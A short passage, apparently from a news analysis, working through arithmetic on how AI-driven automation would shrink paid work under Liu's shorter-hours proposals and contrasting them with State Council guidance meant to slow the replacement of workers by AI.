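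Some arithmetic shows why he wants new kinds of paid work as well as shorter hours. Suppose everyone in the workforce now works 40 hours a week, and 10 to 20 percent of them could do all the necessary work on the same hours. Sharing that work equally would give each person four to eight hours a week. A week of three four-hour days is twelve hours, so there would be jobs for only a third to two thirds of today's workers. The rest would need the safety net or one of Liu's new occupations. He didn't tell 李 who would pay for either.

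The government's plan is more cautious than Liu's proposals. The day after his interview, the General Office of the State Council issued guidance on keeping economic development friendly to employment as AI spreads. 李 reported that the guidance aims to slow the replacement of workers and to control how widely and how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI. That would give people time to adjust, whereas Liu's proposals are for a society in which most of the replacement has already happened.
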